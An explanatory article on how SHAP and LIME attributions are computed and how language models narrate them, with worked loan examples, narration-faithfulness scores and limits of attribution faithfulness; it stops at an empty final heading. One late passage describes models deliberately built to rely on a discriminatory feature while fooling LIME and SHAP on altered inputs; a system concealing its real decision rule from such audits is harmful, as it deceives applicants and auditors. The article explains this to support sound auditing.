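# Two layers of faithfulness when a language model narrates a feature attribution

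## How a prediction becomes an attribution and then a paragraph

A feature attribution is a list of signed numbers, one for each input of a predictive model, showing how much each input contributed to one prediction. Data scientists use these lists to explain models that are too complicated to read directly. The two best-known methods for producing them are SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). The lists are hard for anyone else to understand. A person refused a loan, for example, can do little with a figure such as +0.135. Since about 2023, researchers have used large language models to turn the numbers into a paragraph of reasons. The paragraph is a narration, and the language model that writes it is the narrator.

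Some of the demand comes from the law. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, cite Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which entitles people affected by certain high-risk systems to a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role in a decision. The article covers fields including credit scoring, education and employment. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal often has little else to go on, so it matters whether the paragraph is true. It can go wrong at two separate points, and checking one does not show whether the other is sound.

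### Four things and three links

Consider a bank that lends money to people, some of whom repay and some of whom default. The bank fits a model to records of past borrowers and uses it to predict a new applicant's risk of default from facts about the applicant. An attribution divides that prediction among the facts, and a narration describes the division in prose.

Accuracy is whether the model's predicted risks match what borrowers go on to do. Attribution faithfulness is whether the attribution's numbers correctly describe how the model produces its output. Narration faithfulness is whether the prose matches the attribution table, which is the attribution as the narrator receives it, with feature names, values, contributions and usually averages. If the attribution and narration are both faithful, the prose is true of the model, a property called end-to-end faithfulness.

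The subject here is attribution faithfulness and narration faithfulness. Accuracy comes up only where a reader could easily mistake it for one of them. "Your debt raised your risk" can mean that the model adds points for debt, or that debt makes people default. An attribution supports only the first claim. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call confusing attributions with causal effects a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes uses. If the bank's records exaggerate the danger of debt, an attribution that assigns debt a large contribution may still be faithful to the bad model trained on those records.

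### A loan model small enough to check

Suppose the bank's model gives the risk of default, in percentage points, as

risk = 40 − 0.5 × income + 1 × debt,

with income and debt in thousands. An applicant has an income of 50 and a debt of 30, so the predicted risk is 40 − 25 + 30 = 45. The average applicant has an income of 40 and a debt of 20, for a risk of 40 − 20 + 20 = 40. Real credit models have dozens of inputs and no formula that fits on a line. The advantage of this one is that anybody can hold an explanation up against it. What an attribution method has to explain is the gap of 5 points between the applicant and the average.

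### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who produced it. In SHAP the players are the features and the payoff is the prediction. For a model with *d* features, which together form the set *N*, the contribution of feature *i* is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

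Here *S* is a coalition, a set of features that does not include *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in it. The value *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the features in *S* are known, so the square bracket is the change in the prediction when feature *i* is added. The *d* features can be revealed one at a time in *d*! orders. In |*S*|! × (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! of these, the features revealed before *i* are exactly those in *S*, and the fraction in front of the bracket weights the change by this share of the orders. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the prediction when feature *i* is revealed, taken over all orders.

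The formula doesn't define what it means for a feature to be unknown, and the loan model cannot compute a risk from debt alone. SHAP fills the gaps from a background dataset. It keeps the applicant's own values for the features in *S*, copies the remaining values from a background row and runs the model, then repeats this for every row and averages the results. The background data, or a single reference input used in their place, are called the baseline. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, note that the official SHAP tutorials commonly use 100 background rows. They also note that an exact answer requires 2^(*d* − 1) coalitions for each feature, where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, that is 524,288 coalitions, so general-purpose versions of SHAP use only a sample of them.

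With two features there are only four coalitions, and the average applicant can serve as the baseline.

| Features known | Income used | Debt used | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| income | 50 | 20 | 35 |
| debt | 40 | 30 | 50 |
| income and debt | 50 | 30 | 45 |

If income is added first, it moves the risk from 40 to 35. If it is added after debt, it moves the risk from 50 to 45. The change is −5 either way, so that is income's contribution. Debt adds 10 in either order, so its contribution is +10. The order makes no difference because this model adds up its inputs. In a model that penalised debt more heavily at low incomes, the two changes would differ and the Shapley value would be their mean. For linear models with independent features, Lundberg and Lee's shortcut is to multiply the feature's weight by its value minus its mean, which gives −0.5 × (50 − 40)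 = −5 for income and 1 × (30 − 20) = +10 for debt.

The contributions sum to +5, which is the prediction of 45 minus the baseline of 40, the average applicant's risk. (The constant in the loan formula is also 40, but only by coincidence.) Exact Shapley values always sum to this difference, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They proved that only Shapley values combine local accuracy with two other properties: a missing input gets no contribution, and a feature's contribution cannot fall when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much to the prediction in every coalition as it did before. The second of these is called consistency.

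The proof shows that a prediction has one correct attribution only once *v* is fixed, a condition that is sometimes overlooked. Hwang and colleagues stress that a different background dataset defines a different *v*. Each contribution is a share of the difference between the prediction and a baseline, so changing the baseline changes the difference being divided.

Defining *v* also requires choosing how to fill in missing features, and an attribution that reflects patterns in the data can be mistaken for one that is faithful to the model. Suppose the model also receives the applicant's postcode and ignores it, but postcode correlates with income in the data. If SHAP fills in a missing income without regard to the known postcode, postcode gets a contribution of zero, as it should for a model that never uses it. If SHAP instead draws incomes typical of that postcode, knowing the postcode changes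 the expected prediction, so postcode gets credit. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the right choice depends on the application. The loan figures above use the first method, so they describe the model.

### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, took another route. LIME makes many perturbed copies of the input by switching parts of it off at random: it deletes words from a text, say, or greys out patches of an image. It runs the model on every copy, gives each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The coefficients of that linear model are the attribution. In symbols, LIME looks for the linear function *g* that minimises

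$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where *f* is the model under explanation, *z* is a perturbed copy, and *z′* is the same copy written as a string of ones and zeros for parts kept and parts switched off. The weight π shrinks as *z* gets further from the original input *x*, at a speed that the user sets. LIME also limits the number of features that may appear in *g*, to keep the result readable.

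If switching off a feature in the loan model means setting it to its average, the possible copies are the four rows of the table above. The function 40 − 5 × (income kept) + 10 × (debt kept) fits all four exactly, so LIME returns −5 and +10 whatever the weights, the same as SHAP.

The agreement depends on the loan model being linear. On a model with curves and interactions, the linear fit is an approximation. Its coefficients depend on the weights and the sample, and they need not sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. Lundberg and Lee found one weighting under which this kind of regression returns Shapley values, and Kernel SHAP, a common version of SHAP, uses it. LIME's weights, which were chosen by judgement, do not return Shapley values. Ribeiro and colleagues asked only for "local fidelity", agreement with the model near one case, and warned that a strongly non-linear model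 may have no faithful linear explanation even there. They also suggested measuring the quality of the fit on the perturbed copies and showing it to the user.

### What the narrator receives

For the loan applicant the attribution table looks like this.

| Feature | Applicant's value | Average | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| Income | 50 | 40 | −5 |

Given the table, the predicted risk and the usual instructions, a language model would write something close to the following:

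> The model estimates a 45% risk that you will default on this loan. The most important factor was your debt of 30,000, which is well above the average of 20,000 and raised your risk. Your income of 50,000 is higher than the average of 40,000 and lowered your risk, but not by enough to offset the debt.

The usual instructions are fairly similar. In *How good is my story?*, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024) give the narrator a description of the dataset, a summary of how SHAP works, the predicted probability and a table of the four features with the largest contributions. Each row holds the feature's name, SHAP value, actual value, training-set average and a short description. They forbid lists and tables in the output and aim for ten sentences. They also tell the narrator to suggest why each feature might have had its effect, so in their sample narration, about a football award, the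 narrator explains that scoring goals is a key factor in a team's performance. This is common knowledge, but it isn't in the table. The paper states that it generally assumes the SHAP table is correct, and it uses "faithfulness" to mean agreement between narration and table.

The prompt that Van den Bulck and colleagues published in November 2026 follows the same plan, with three features instead of four and a limit of 250 words. It gives averages for accepted applicants only. The narrator must state the ranking and direction of the features and advise the applicant on what to do next, but must not quote the SHAP values or discuss "model internals, algorithms, or training details". In one resulting narration, the strongest reason given for refusing a loan is its 48-month term, since approved applicants average around 18 months, and the borrower is advised to ask for a shorter loan. By the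 paper's measures this text is fully faithful to its table, but the SHAP values divide up the prediction for a 48-month loan and do not include the prediction for an 18-month one. The prompt also omits the background data behind the SHAP values and how much those values might change if recomputed, so a narrator could not report either even if the rules allowed it.

Other systems adjust the wording to the reader. *ContextualSHAP* (2025), a software package that sends SHAP results to ChatGPT, lets the developer replace cryptic feature names with readable ones and specify the language and the reader's level of expertise.

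### From templates to language models

Researchers were turning attributions into sentences before language models did it. Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, assigned each feature a role by comparing its effect on the case at hand with its usual effect, and wrote a few template sentences for each role, such as "[feature] exhibits typical evidence in support of the prediction". Yang, Negoescu and Ahammad (2021), in *CrystalCandle*, described a LinkedIn system that turned lists of top features from LIME or SHAP, with entries like "hire_cntr_s3", into sentences for sales staff about job posts and views. They decided against neural text generation because it needed many example explanations, and sales teams do not usually write down how they reach their decisions.

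For *Natural Language Explanations for Machine Learning Classification Decisions*, Burton, Al Moubayed and Enshaei had eight computer scientists write 700 descriptions of attribution charts. They used the 469 that passed an accuracy check to train two mid-sized language models, T5 and BART. GPT-4 made this training unnecessary. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) put the SHAP table in a prompt and asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the model could have made its prediction. Members of the public found the results convincing in 93.2% of cases.

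That figure measures plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to its reader, which is independent of faithfulness. In the paper's loan example, the narration reads smoothly but says the applicant lives in "their own house", while the table beside it lists the housing as rented. Five of the data scientists Martens and colleagues surveyed also noticed that the stories made assumptions that were not necessarily correct.

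Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, made the arrangement more systematic. Their Narrator, built on GPT-4o, receives triples of feature name, value and contribution, and imitates the style of a few narrations written by the user. Given a living area of 2,090 square feet with a contribution of 16,382.07, it writes that the living space "increases the predicted house price by about $16,400". A second component, the Grader, scores the text against the triples and can withhold text that scores poorly. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) criticizes a system that splits the writing among four language-model agents because none of them finds and repairs errors. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, want narrators to move further from the list format. Instead of reporting that an age of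 22 contributed −0.12, their preferred version calls the applicant's age "the strongest counterweight" to the credit amount and links each feature to the next as cause and effect.

Some methods still use templates. *MorphoSHAP* (2026), which explains image classifiers, converts Shapley values into text by fixed rules instead of a language model, so that the text stays strictly faithful to the values. This guarantee covers only the step from values to text. If the Shapley values misrepresent the classifier, the template will reproduce the error.

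## Faithfulness of the narration to the attribution

Text from a language model, unlike text from a template, is not guaranteed to match the scores, so researchers have to compare it with the attribution table. *Saliency Map Verbalization* (Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues, 2023) defined what this comparison should cover.

They worked with text classifiers, whose features are words. In their notation, *W* is the input text, *m* is the model, and the explainer *e* is the attribution method, which gives every word a score:

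$$e(W, m) = S$$

A verbalizer *v*, which may be a template or a language model, then turns the words and scores into prose:

$$v(W, S) = S_V$$

The model *m* appears in the first equation but not in the second. Because the verbalizer receives only the text and the scores, Feldhus and colleagues treat *S* as fixed and call the faithfulness of *e* to *m* "extrinsic to the verbalization". They ask only whether the prose translates *S* correctly. They call this property explainer-faithfulness, and it is the same as narration faithfulness. Prose is unfaithful in this sense if, for example, it describes as important a word that does not occur in the input, or treats a negative score as positive.

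The definition doesn't require the scores to describe the model. Feldhus and colleagues allow the explainer to be a human expert who assigns relevance scores by judgement. Prose that reported the expert's scores correctly would be explainer-faithful, even if the model had used none of the words the expert scored as relevant.

A narration can also report a few scores correctly and omit the rest. Feldhus and colleagues therefore define coverage as the mentioned features' share of the total attribution, ignoring signs. In the loan example, debt contributed +10 and income −5, so a narration that mentions only debt covers 10 of 15 points, or 67%. Full coverage is not the goal, since a paragraph that discussed every word of a film review would be unreadable. *NEURON* (2026) reports that, by a similar measure, a clinical system's narrations covered 94% of the total SHAP attribution.

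### An early test with readers

Feldhus and colleagues also tested which kind of explanation best helps people predict a model's output. They used two classifiers built on the language model BERT. One labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other sorted news articles into four topics. They scored the words in each text with Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that uses the model's gradients. Ten participants with a background in computational linguistics read each text with one explanation and guessed the label the classifier had chosen. The explanation was a heatmap colouring the words by score, a set of words extracted from the text, a few template sentences, or prose written by GPT-3.5.

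| Explanation | Film reviews: correct guesses | News articles: correct guesses | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | 90.8% | 79.8% | 85.3% |
| Extracted words | 85.9% | not tested | – |
| Template sentences | 87.5% | 79.5% | 83.5% |
| GPT-3.5 prose | 94.1% | 77.6% | 85.8% |

GPT-3.5 had the best average, and participants rated its prose the most helpful and the easiest to understand. But it was less faithful to the scores than the templates were. In one review it changed "good premise" to "bad premise". It interpreted negative scores correctly in only 72.5% of its texts about film reviews, and it tended to leave out high-scoring words that would seem unimportant to a reader, such as function words.

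The lead over heatmaps is only half a point, and it comes entirely from the film reviews. Still, it is awkward that prose with these errors did no worse than a direct display of the scores. The prose may have given away BERT's label. GPT-3.5 had seen that label and often repeated it, so the researchers deleted the label and close synonyms from its texts, but other hints may have remained. The results for reviews that BERT misclassified fit this explanation. The text of those reviews points away from BERT's label, yet readers of the prose guessed it 84.7% of the time, against 74.5% for readers of the heatmap. The prose clearly carried information about the prediction, but that information need not have come from the scores.

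GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, and a more recent experiment found no benefit from adding a narration. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had language models, in place of human readers, estimate the size of the error in a forecast of household electricity use. The language models were right 41.7% of the time when given the SHAP values and the forecasting model's performance figures, and 39.2% of the time when also given a narration, a difference small enough to be chance.

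A reader's success at such tasks depends on many things besides the accuracy of the prose. Researchers now measure narration faithfulness by comparing the text directly with the table.

### Rank, sign and value

The usual procedure comes from Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues. A second language model, the extractor, reads the narration without seeing the contributions. For each feature mentioned, it records three things: the feature's rank in order of importance, the sign of its effect, and its value if the text gives a number. A simple program then compares these entries with the table. For rank, sign and value separately, the score is

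$$\text{agreement} = \frac{\text{extracted entries that match the table}}{\text{all extracted entries}}$$

The loan narration quoted earlier scores 100% on all three. It puts debt first and income second, gives both effects the right direction, and states the correct amounts. A careless narrator might have written this instead:

> Your high income was the main reason for your risk of default. Your debt of 35,000 raised it further.

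| Feature | Rank in table | Rank in text | Sign in table | Sign in text | Value in table | Value in text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 1 | 2 | + | + | 30 | 35 |
| Income | 2 | 1 | − | + | 50 | not stated |

Rank agreement is 0 out of 2, sign agreement is 1 out of 2, and value agreement is 0 out of 1. The rank score is harsh because swapping two features makes both ranks wrong. This is one reason published rank scores are usually lower than sign and value scores.

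The value score depends on how a study treats numbers that the narration leaves out. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues ignore them, as in the calculation above. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* counts them as correct, which would raise the value score of the careless narration from 0% to 50%. Value scores from the two papers are therefore not directly comparable.

The extractor can make mistakes too, so Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested it for both missed errors and false alarms. They shuffled the contributions in 60 tables, had GPT-4o narrate the shuffled versions, and compared the extractor's output with the original tables. This exposed errors in all 60 narrations. They then ran the extractor on 60 narrations written by members of the research team. It flagged eight, of which seven contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording and one was correct.

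This is good evidence that the method catches badly wrong narrations, but weaker evidence that it catches subtle errors, because shuffling a table usually creates several mistakes at once and the extractor needed to find only one to flag the text. The researchers also assumed that the 52 unflagged human narrations were correct.

### Scores in 2024 and 2026

In 2024, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large on 60 tables of four features each. With detailed instructions, the models scored 96% to 99% on sign and on value, and 82% to 93% on rank. With a short prompt that did not specify what to emphasise, rank agreement fell to between 64% and 80%. The human writers were no more accurate overall, doing better than most of the models on rank, about the same on sign, and slightly worse on value.

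Van den Bulck and colleagues published comparable figures in November 2026. Their five narrators explained 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, employment and education, using the three most important features for each.

| Narrator | Value | Sign | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
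| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 got about one sign in 70 wrong, and the two small models got about one in four wrong. Pratama and Tseng (2026) audited an even smaller narrator in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, and in one credit case it reversed the direction of three of the four factors it received. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 of their extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

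Narrations can score high per feature even when many of them contain an error, because each narration can go wrong in several places. *An Agentic Approach* started with 100 narrations by DeepSeek-V3, deliberately taken from the worst of four runs. Their per-feature scores averaged 90% for rank, 96% for sign and 99% for value, but 31 of the narrations contained at least one error.

The system then sent the detected errors back to a narrator for correction. After Claude Sonnet 4.5 revised the narrations for two rounds, only three still had errors. That number fell to one when five language models extracted the entries and voted on them. The researchers also let five narrators revise for up to ten rounds. Of the 500 final texts, 27 still failed the check, but the researchers inspected them and attributed 23 of the failures to the extractor. Many of those errors came from wording like "slightly"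 and "minor", which leaves the order of two features unclear.

These results are for short tables. When *An Agentic Approach* increased the number of features from four to eight, rank agreement after revision ranged from 80% to 97%, depending on the narrator. But when a strong model describes only three or four features, narration errors are now uncommon and can often be corrected. The scores don't measure how many errors were already in the table.

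### When the table is wrong

Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state that their scores also measure faithfulness to the model only if the SHAP table is itself fully faithful. Van den Bulck and colleagues call the SHAP values the "ground truth" and leave the fairness of the predictive model and the SHAP values to future work.

*An Agentic Approach* also assumes that the attribution is faithful to the model. When its checker finds no errors, it sends the message "After checking, the narrative is 100% faithful to the SHAP table" to the narrator, not to a loan applicant. That wording is accurate, but elsewhere the paper shortens the result to "100% faithfulness", which a reader could easily take for a statement about the model.

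The loan example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose the bank replaces its model with a new one:

risk = 20 + 0.5 × income.

This model ignores debt and treats a higher income as a sign of greater risk. It happens to predict the same risks as the old model for the applicant with an income of 50 (45) and for the average applicant (40). Suppose the bank forgets to update its explanation software, which keeps analysing the old model. The table still gives debt +10 and income −5, and the narrator writes the same paragraph as before.

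That paragraph scores 100% on rank, sign and value, but both of its reasons are false. Debt had no effect on the new prediction, and income raised the risk instead of lowering it.

A check that uses only the table and the text cannot reveal this, because both are the same whether the bank is using the old model or the new one. A better extractor, a vote among several extractors or more rounds of revision would not help. Some faulty SHAP tables can be detected by adding up the contributions, which should equal the prediction minus the baseline prediction, but here they add up to 5, as they should. Most narrators also receive only the top three or four features, which makes the sum impossible to check.

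A true statement can lower a narration's scores. If the narrator had written that income raised the applicant's risk, it would have been right about the new model but lost half its sign score. Narrators sometimes depart from a table in this way. When Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues inverted the signs in their tables, some narrations gave the original signs.

Detecting a fault in the table requires evidence from the model. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) criticise systems that let a language model run explanation tools and then put the output into words as though it were reliable. They argue that a meaningful check must be able to contradict a claim, which requires querying the model. In the loan example, a single query refutes the claim that the applicant's high debt raised the risk. If the bank lowers the debt from 30 to 20 and runs the new model again, the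 risk stays at 45.

Kim and colleagues built a system that divides a draft explanation into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones in this way. They tried it on AI players trained for Crafter, a survival game. They scored each explanation by having a language model use it to predict what the player would do in altered situations, then running the player to check the predictions. The predictions were correct 17% of the time without verification, 18% when the language model reflected on its own draft, and 46% when the claims were tested against the player.

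Each explanation leads to its own set of predictions, some harder than others, so the 46% is not the share of true statements in the explanations. The comparison between the versions is more informative. Reflection gave the language model no new evidence about how the player behaved, and it barely changed the score. All three versions were about equally fluent, rated between 0.96 and 0.99 out of 1, so a reader could not have told which explanations were better from how well they were written.

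## Faithfulness of the attribution to the model

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that many researchers conflated plausibility with faithfulness. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, however convincing people find it. They suggest the worst case may be a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a persuasive but false explanation. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds a separate quality, utility, which is whether the explanation helps people achieve their goals.

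Testing an attribution requires running the model, as the outdated loan table showed. People's judgments of faithfulness can't replace this test, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they would find the predictions with highlighted punctuation less convincing, but the highlights would have nothing to do with how the model works.

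### Tests and what they take for granted

One kind of test removes features. If an attribution ranks a feature highly, removing that feature should change the prediction, and removing a low-ranked one should not. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, turn this into a score. For a single case it is

$$F = \frac{\sum_j a_j\,\bigl|f(x) - f(x^{(-j)})\bigr|}{\sum_j |a_j|}$$

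where *a_j* is the contribution of feature *j* and *x*^(−*j*) is the input with that feature altered or masked. In the loan example, setting debt to its average moves the original model's risk by 10 points, and setting income to its average moves it by 5. The score is (10 × 10 − 5 × 5) / 15 = 5. If the bank switches to the model that ignores debt but keeps the old table, the score drops to −1.7, so the test catches the outdated table. But the formula keeps the sign of each contribution and drops the sign of each change. A table that wrongly gave income +5 would score 8.3 on the original model, better than the correct table.

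Removal tests assume that features contribute independently, so that removing them one at a time captures their full effect. They also assume that the model's output for the altered input is meaningful. Setting a 19-year-old's years of employment to an average of 15 creates an applicant who cannot exist, and the model's output for that applicant is an extrapolation far from its training data.

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make this problem part of the definition of faithfulness, which they split into agreement and validity. Agreement means that the attribution predicts what happens when someone intervenes on the model:

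$$|\Delta - \hat{\Delta}| \le \xi$$

Here Δ is the observed change in the output, Δ̂ is the change implied by the attribution's scores alone, and ξ is a tolerance. The loan table implies lowering debt from 30 to 20 will lower the risk by 10 points. The error is 0 for the original model and 10 for the replacement. Validity means the model's training covered inputs like the altered one. An attribution is therefore faithful only with respect to a particular model, a family of interventions and a tolerance.

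The two conditions separate faults that a single score would combine. The gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so it fails on agreement if the user wants to know the effect of a large one. SHAP fails on validity if it fills in missing features with values that make no sense together. Madsen and colleagues' solution is to train the model on the kind of input used in the test. Their language model, Steerling-8B, learned by filling in masked words, so inputs with missing words resemble its training data.

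Ordinary credit models have not had such training. If the validity condition were applied strictly, many attributions of existing models would count as unfaithful, even ones that correctly predict the effect of a change. A bank can at least check agreement by running its model, and it can search its records for applicants who resemble the altered applicant.

A third kind of test measures how closely a simple substitute, such as LIME's linear model, reproduces the original model's outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call this fidelity. It rests on the assumption that two models reason alike if they make the same predictions, and they leave open whether that assumption is sound. A good fit shows agreement only on the perturbed copies of the input used to measure it, weighted as the user chose.

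### An exact attribution of zero

A perfectly computed attribution can still mislead a reader. Suppose a small model gives a risk score based on two yes-or-no features, whether the applicant owns a home and whether they have a guarantor.

| Owns a home | Has a guarantor | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 3 |
| no | yes | 0 |
| yes | no | 0 |
| yes | yes | 1 |

With 0 for no and 1 for yes, this is the function *f*(0,0) = 3, *f*(0,1) = 0, *f*(1,0) = 0, *f*(1,1) = 1. Half of all applicants own a home, half have a guarantor, and the two are independent, so the average score is 1. The applicant in question has both and also scores 1.

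To find the Shapley values, SHAP averages over whatever is unknown.

| Features known | Average risk score |
|---|---|
| none | (3 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 1 |
| home | (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 |
| guarantor | (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 |
| both | 1 |

Revealing home ownership first moves the score from 1 to 0.5, and revealing it second moves the score from 0.5 back to 1. Its contribution is the average of −0.5 and +0.5, which is 0. The guarantor's contribution is 0 by the same calculation.

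The calculation is correct. It uses every coalition, so a second run would give the same result. The contributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline, and the other axioms hold too. A narrator that reported this table faithfully would write that neither the home nor the guarantor affected the risk score. But the score would fall from 1 to 0 if the applicant lost either one.

An agreement test exposes the problem, since the table implies no change and the observed change is 1. LIME would at least give a warning. If it changes yes to no at random and weights all four combinations equally, it gives each feature −1, but the linear fit accounts for only a third of the variation in the scores. If the weights favour copies that differ from the applicant in only one feature, the coefficients approach +1, the effect of each feature when the other is present.

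The zeros come from applicants who have neither a home nor a guarantor. If the model gave those applicants a score of *c* instead of 3, each contribution would be (3 − *c*) / 8. With *c* = 0 it would be +0.375, and with *c* = 7 it would be −0.5. Whatever the value of *c*, losing the home or the guarantor would still take this applicant from 1 to 0. The contribution can therefore be positive, negative or zero while the effect of changing one feature stays the same.

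### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that this is a general problem. Their theorems cover attribution methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete, or locally accurate, if the contributions sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction. It is linear if, when a model just adds up a separate function of each feature, each contribution depends only on that feature's own function.

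Bilodeau and colleagues show that, whatever contribution a feature receives in a particular case, the model could behave in any way as that feature varies within a range around its current value. A contribution of +5 for income is therefore compatible with a risk that rises, falls or stays the same as income increases within that range.

Suppose a user wants to know which of two behaviours a model has, and decides by looking at the attribution. Specificity is the chance of being right if the model has one behaviour, and sensitivity is the chance of being right if it has the other, each taken for the worst possible model. The main theorem is

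$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both. No rule for reading the attribution can guarantee anything better.

The theorem requires continuous features, although the proof would extend to discrete features with more than a few values. It also requires a baseline that includes values outside the range of interest, and a set of possible models varied enough to include certain piecewise linear functions, as neural networks do. Linear models are exempt, so the problem did not arise in the original loan table. The theorem is also a worst-case result, so it does not show that SHAP is usually misleading about the models that people actually train.

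Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three image. They used attributions to judge whether increasing a feature would raise the model's output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the image datasets.

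Part of the result for the first question comes from the rule used to interpret the scores in the experiment. Under that rule, a higher contribution means that increasing the feature raises the output. This reading is common but wrong even for the linear loan model. An applicant with a debt of 10, below the average of 20, gets a contribution of −10 for debt, although more debt would raise the risk. A reader who knew the average could correct for this. The theorem is not affected, because it covers every way of interpreting the score.

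Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as meaning that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the trial's measured outcome. The home and guarantor example shows why this conclusion does not follow from a near-zero value.

They advise deciding exactly what to find out and then querying the model directly. For a model whose output cannot change faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check ten features for sensitivity to a 5% change, with no false alarms and more than 90% of real effects detected.

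### Failures of SHAP scores and proposed corrections

Huang and Marques-Silva reached a similar conclusion through logic. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values are enough to guarantee the prediction. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) gives functions in which a relevant feature has an exact Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant feature has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in Boolean functions with any number of variables.

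Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*, describe a model with two on-or-off features, A and B. Its output is 1 whenever A is on. When A is off, the output is 1.5 if B is on and −0.5 if B is off. When both features are on, A alone guarantees the output of 1, yet the Shapley value is 0 for A and 0.25 for B. A narrator given these values would wrongly name B as the only reason for the output.

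*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers the possible objection that such examples are small and artificial by arguing that there are a great many of them. This establishes that the failure can occur in many functions, but a bank cannot tell from it how often its own model is affected.

The critics want to keep Shapley values. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the flaws solely to the choice of *v*, the function that gives each coalition its value. Létoffé and colleagues replace the average prediction with a test in which *v*(*S*) is 1 if fixing the features in *S* guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. In their example, A then gets 1 and B gets 0. In the home and guarantor example, neither feature guarantees the score alone but the two together do, so each gets 0.5.

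The corrected scores are never negative, so a narrator could no longer use them to tell an applicant which facts raised the risk and which lowered it. They also sum to 1 instead of to a difference in risk, and they are harder to compute for some types of model. Létoffé and colleagues suggest an alternative that needs less computation. It applies the ordinary SHAP software to a function that indicates whether the model's output stays the same. On six small decision trees, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 of 112 cases, and the alternative never did. However, those trees came from earlier work on SHAP's failures, and the alternative has no guarantee.

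SHAP's defenders can answer that a Shapley value is only a share of the difference from the average prediction, not a claim about which features guarantee a prediction or what would happen if one of them changed. In the home and guarantor example, the difference is 0 and so are the shares. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) criticises Shapley values for this same limitation, arguing that the game-theoretic problem is not the one users need solved. The defence justifies the number 0, but not a sentence telling the applicant that the guarantor made no difference.

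### Models that conceal a feature

A model's builder can also cause these failures on purpose. Slack and colleagues found in 2020 that a model can be built to rely on one feature while LIME and SHAP attribute its output to others. Both methods run the model on altered inputs, so a model that treats those inputs differently from real ones can apply a harmless rule to them and a discriminatory rule to actual applicants. The attribution would then correctly describe the model's behavior on inputs that no applicant submits. Madsen and colleagues' validity condition addresses this danger.

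The opposite error, crediting a feature the model does not use, can happen without bad intent. Tan and colleagues trained classifiers and then added a feature that tracked the classifier's output, such as a bright pixel in the corner of an image, only at the time of explanation. Several methods, including LIME and SHAP, shifted credit to the new feature. The experiment relies on the assumption that the classifier ignores the pixel, since nothing in training rewarded using it. But a network may still respond to a pixel that was never lit during training, in which case some of the credit would be correct.

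### Whether there is one true attribution

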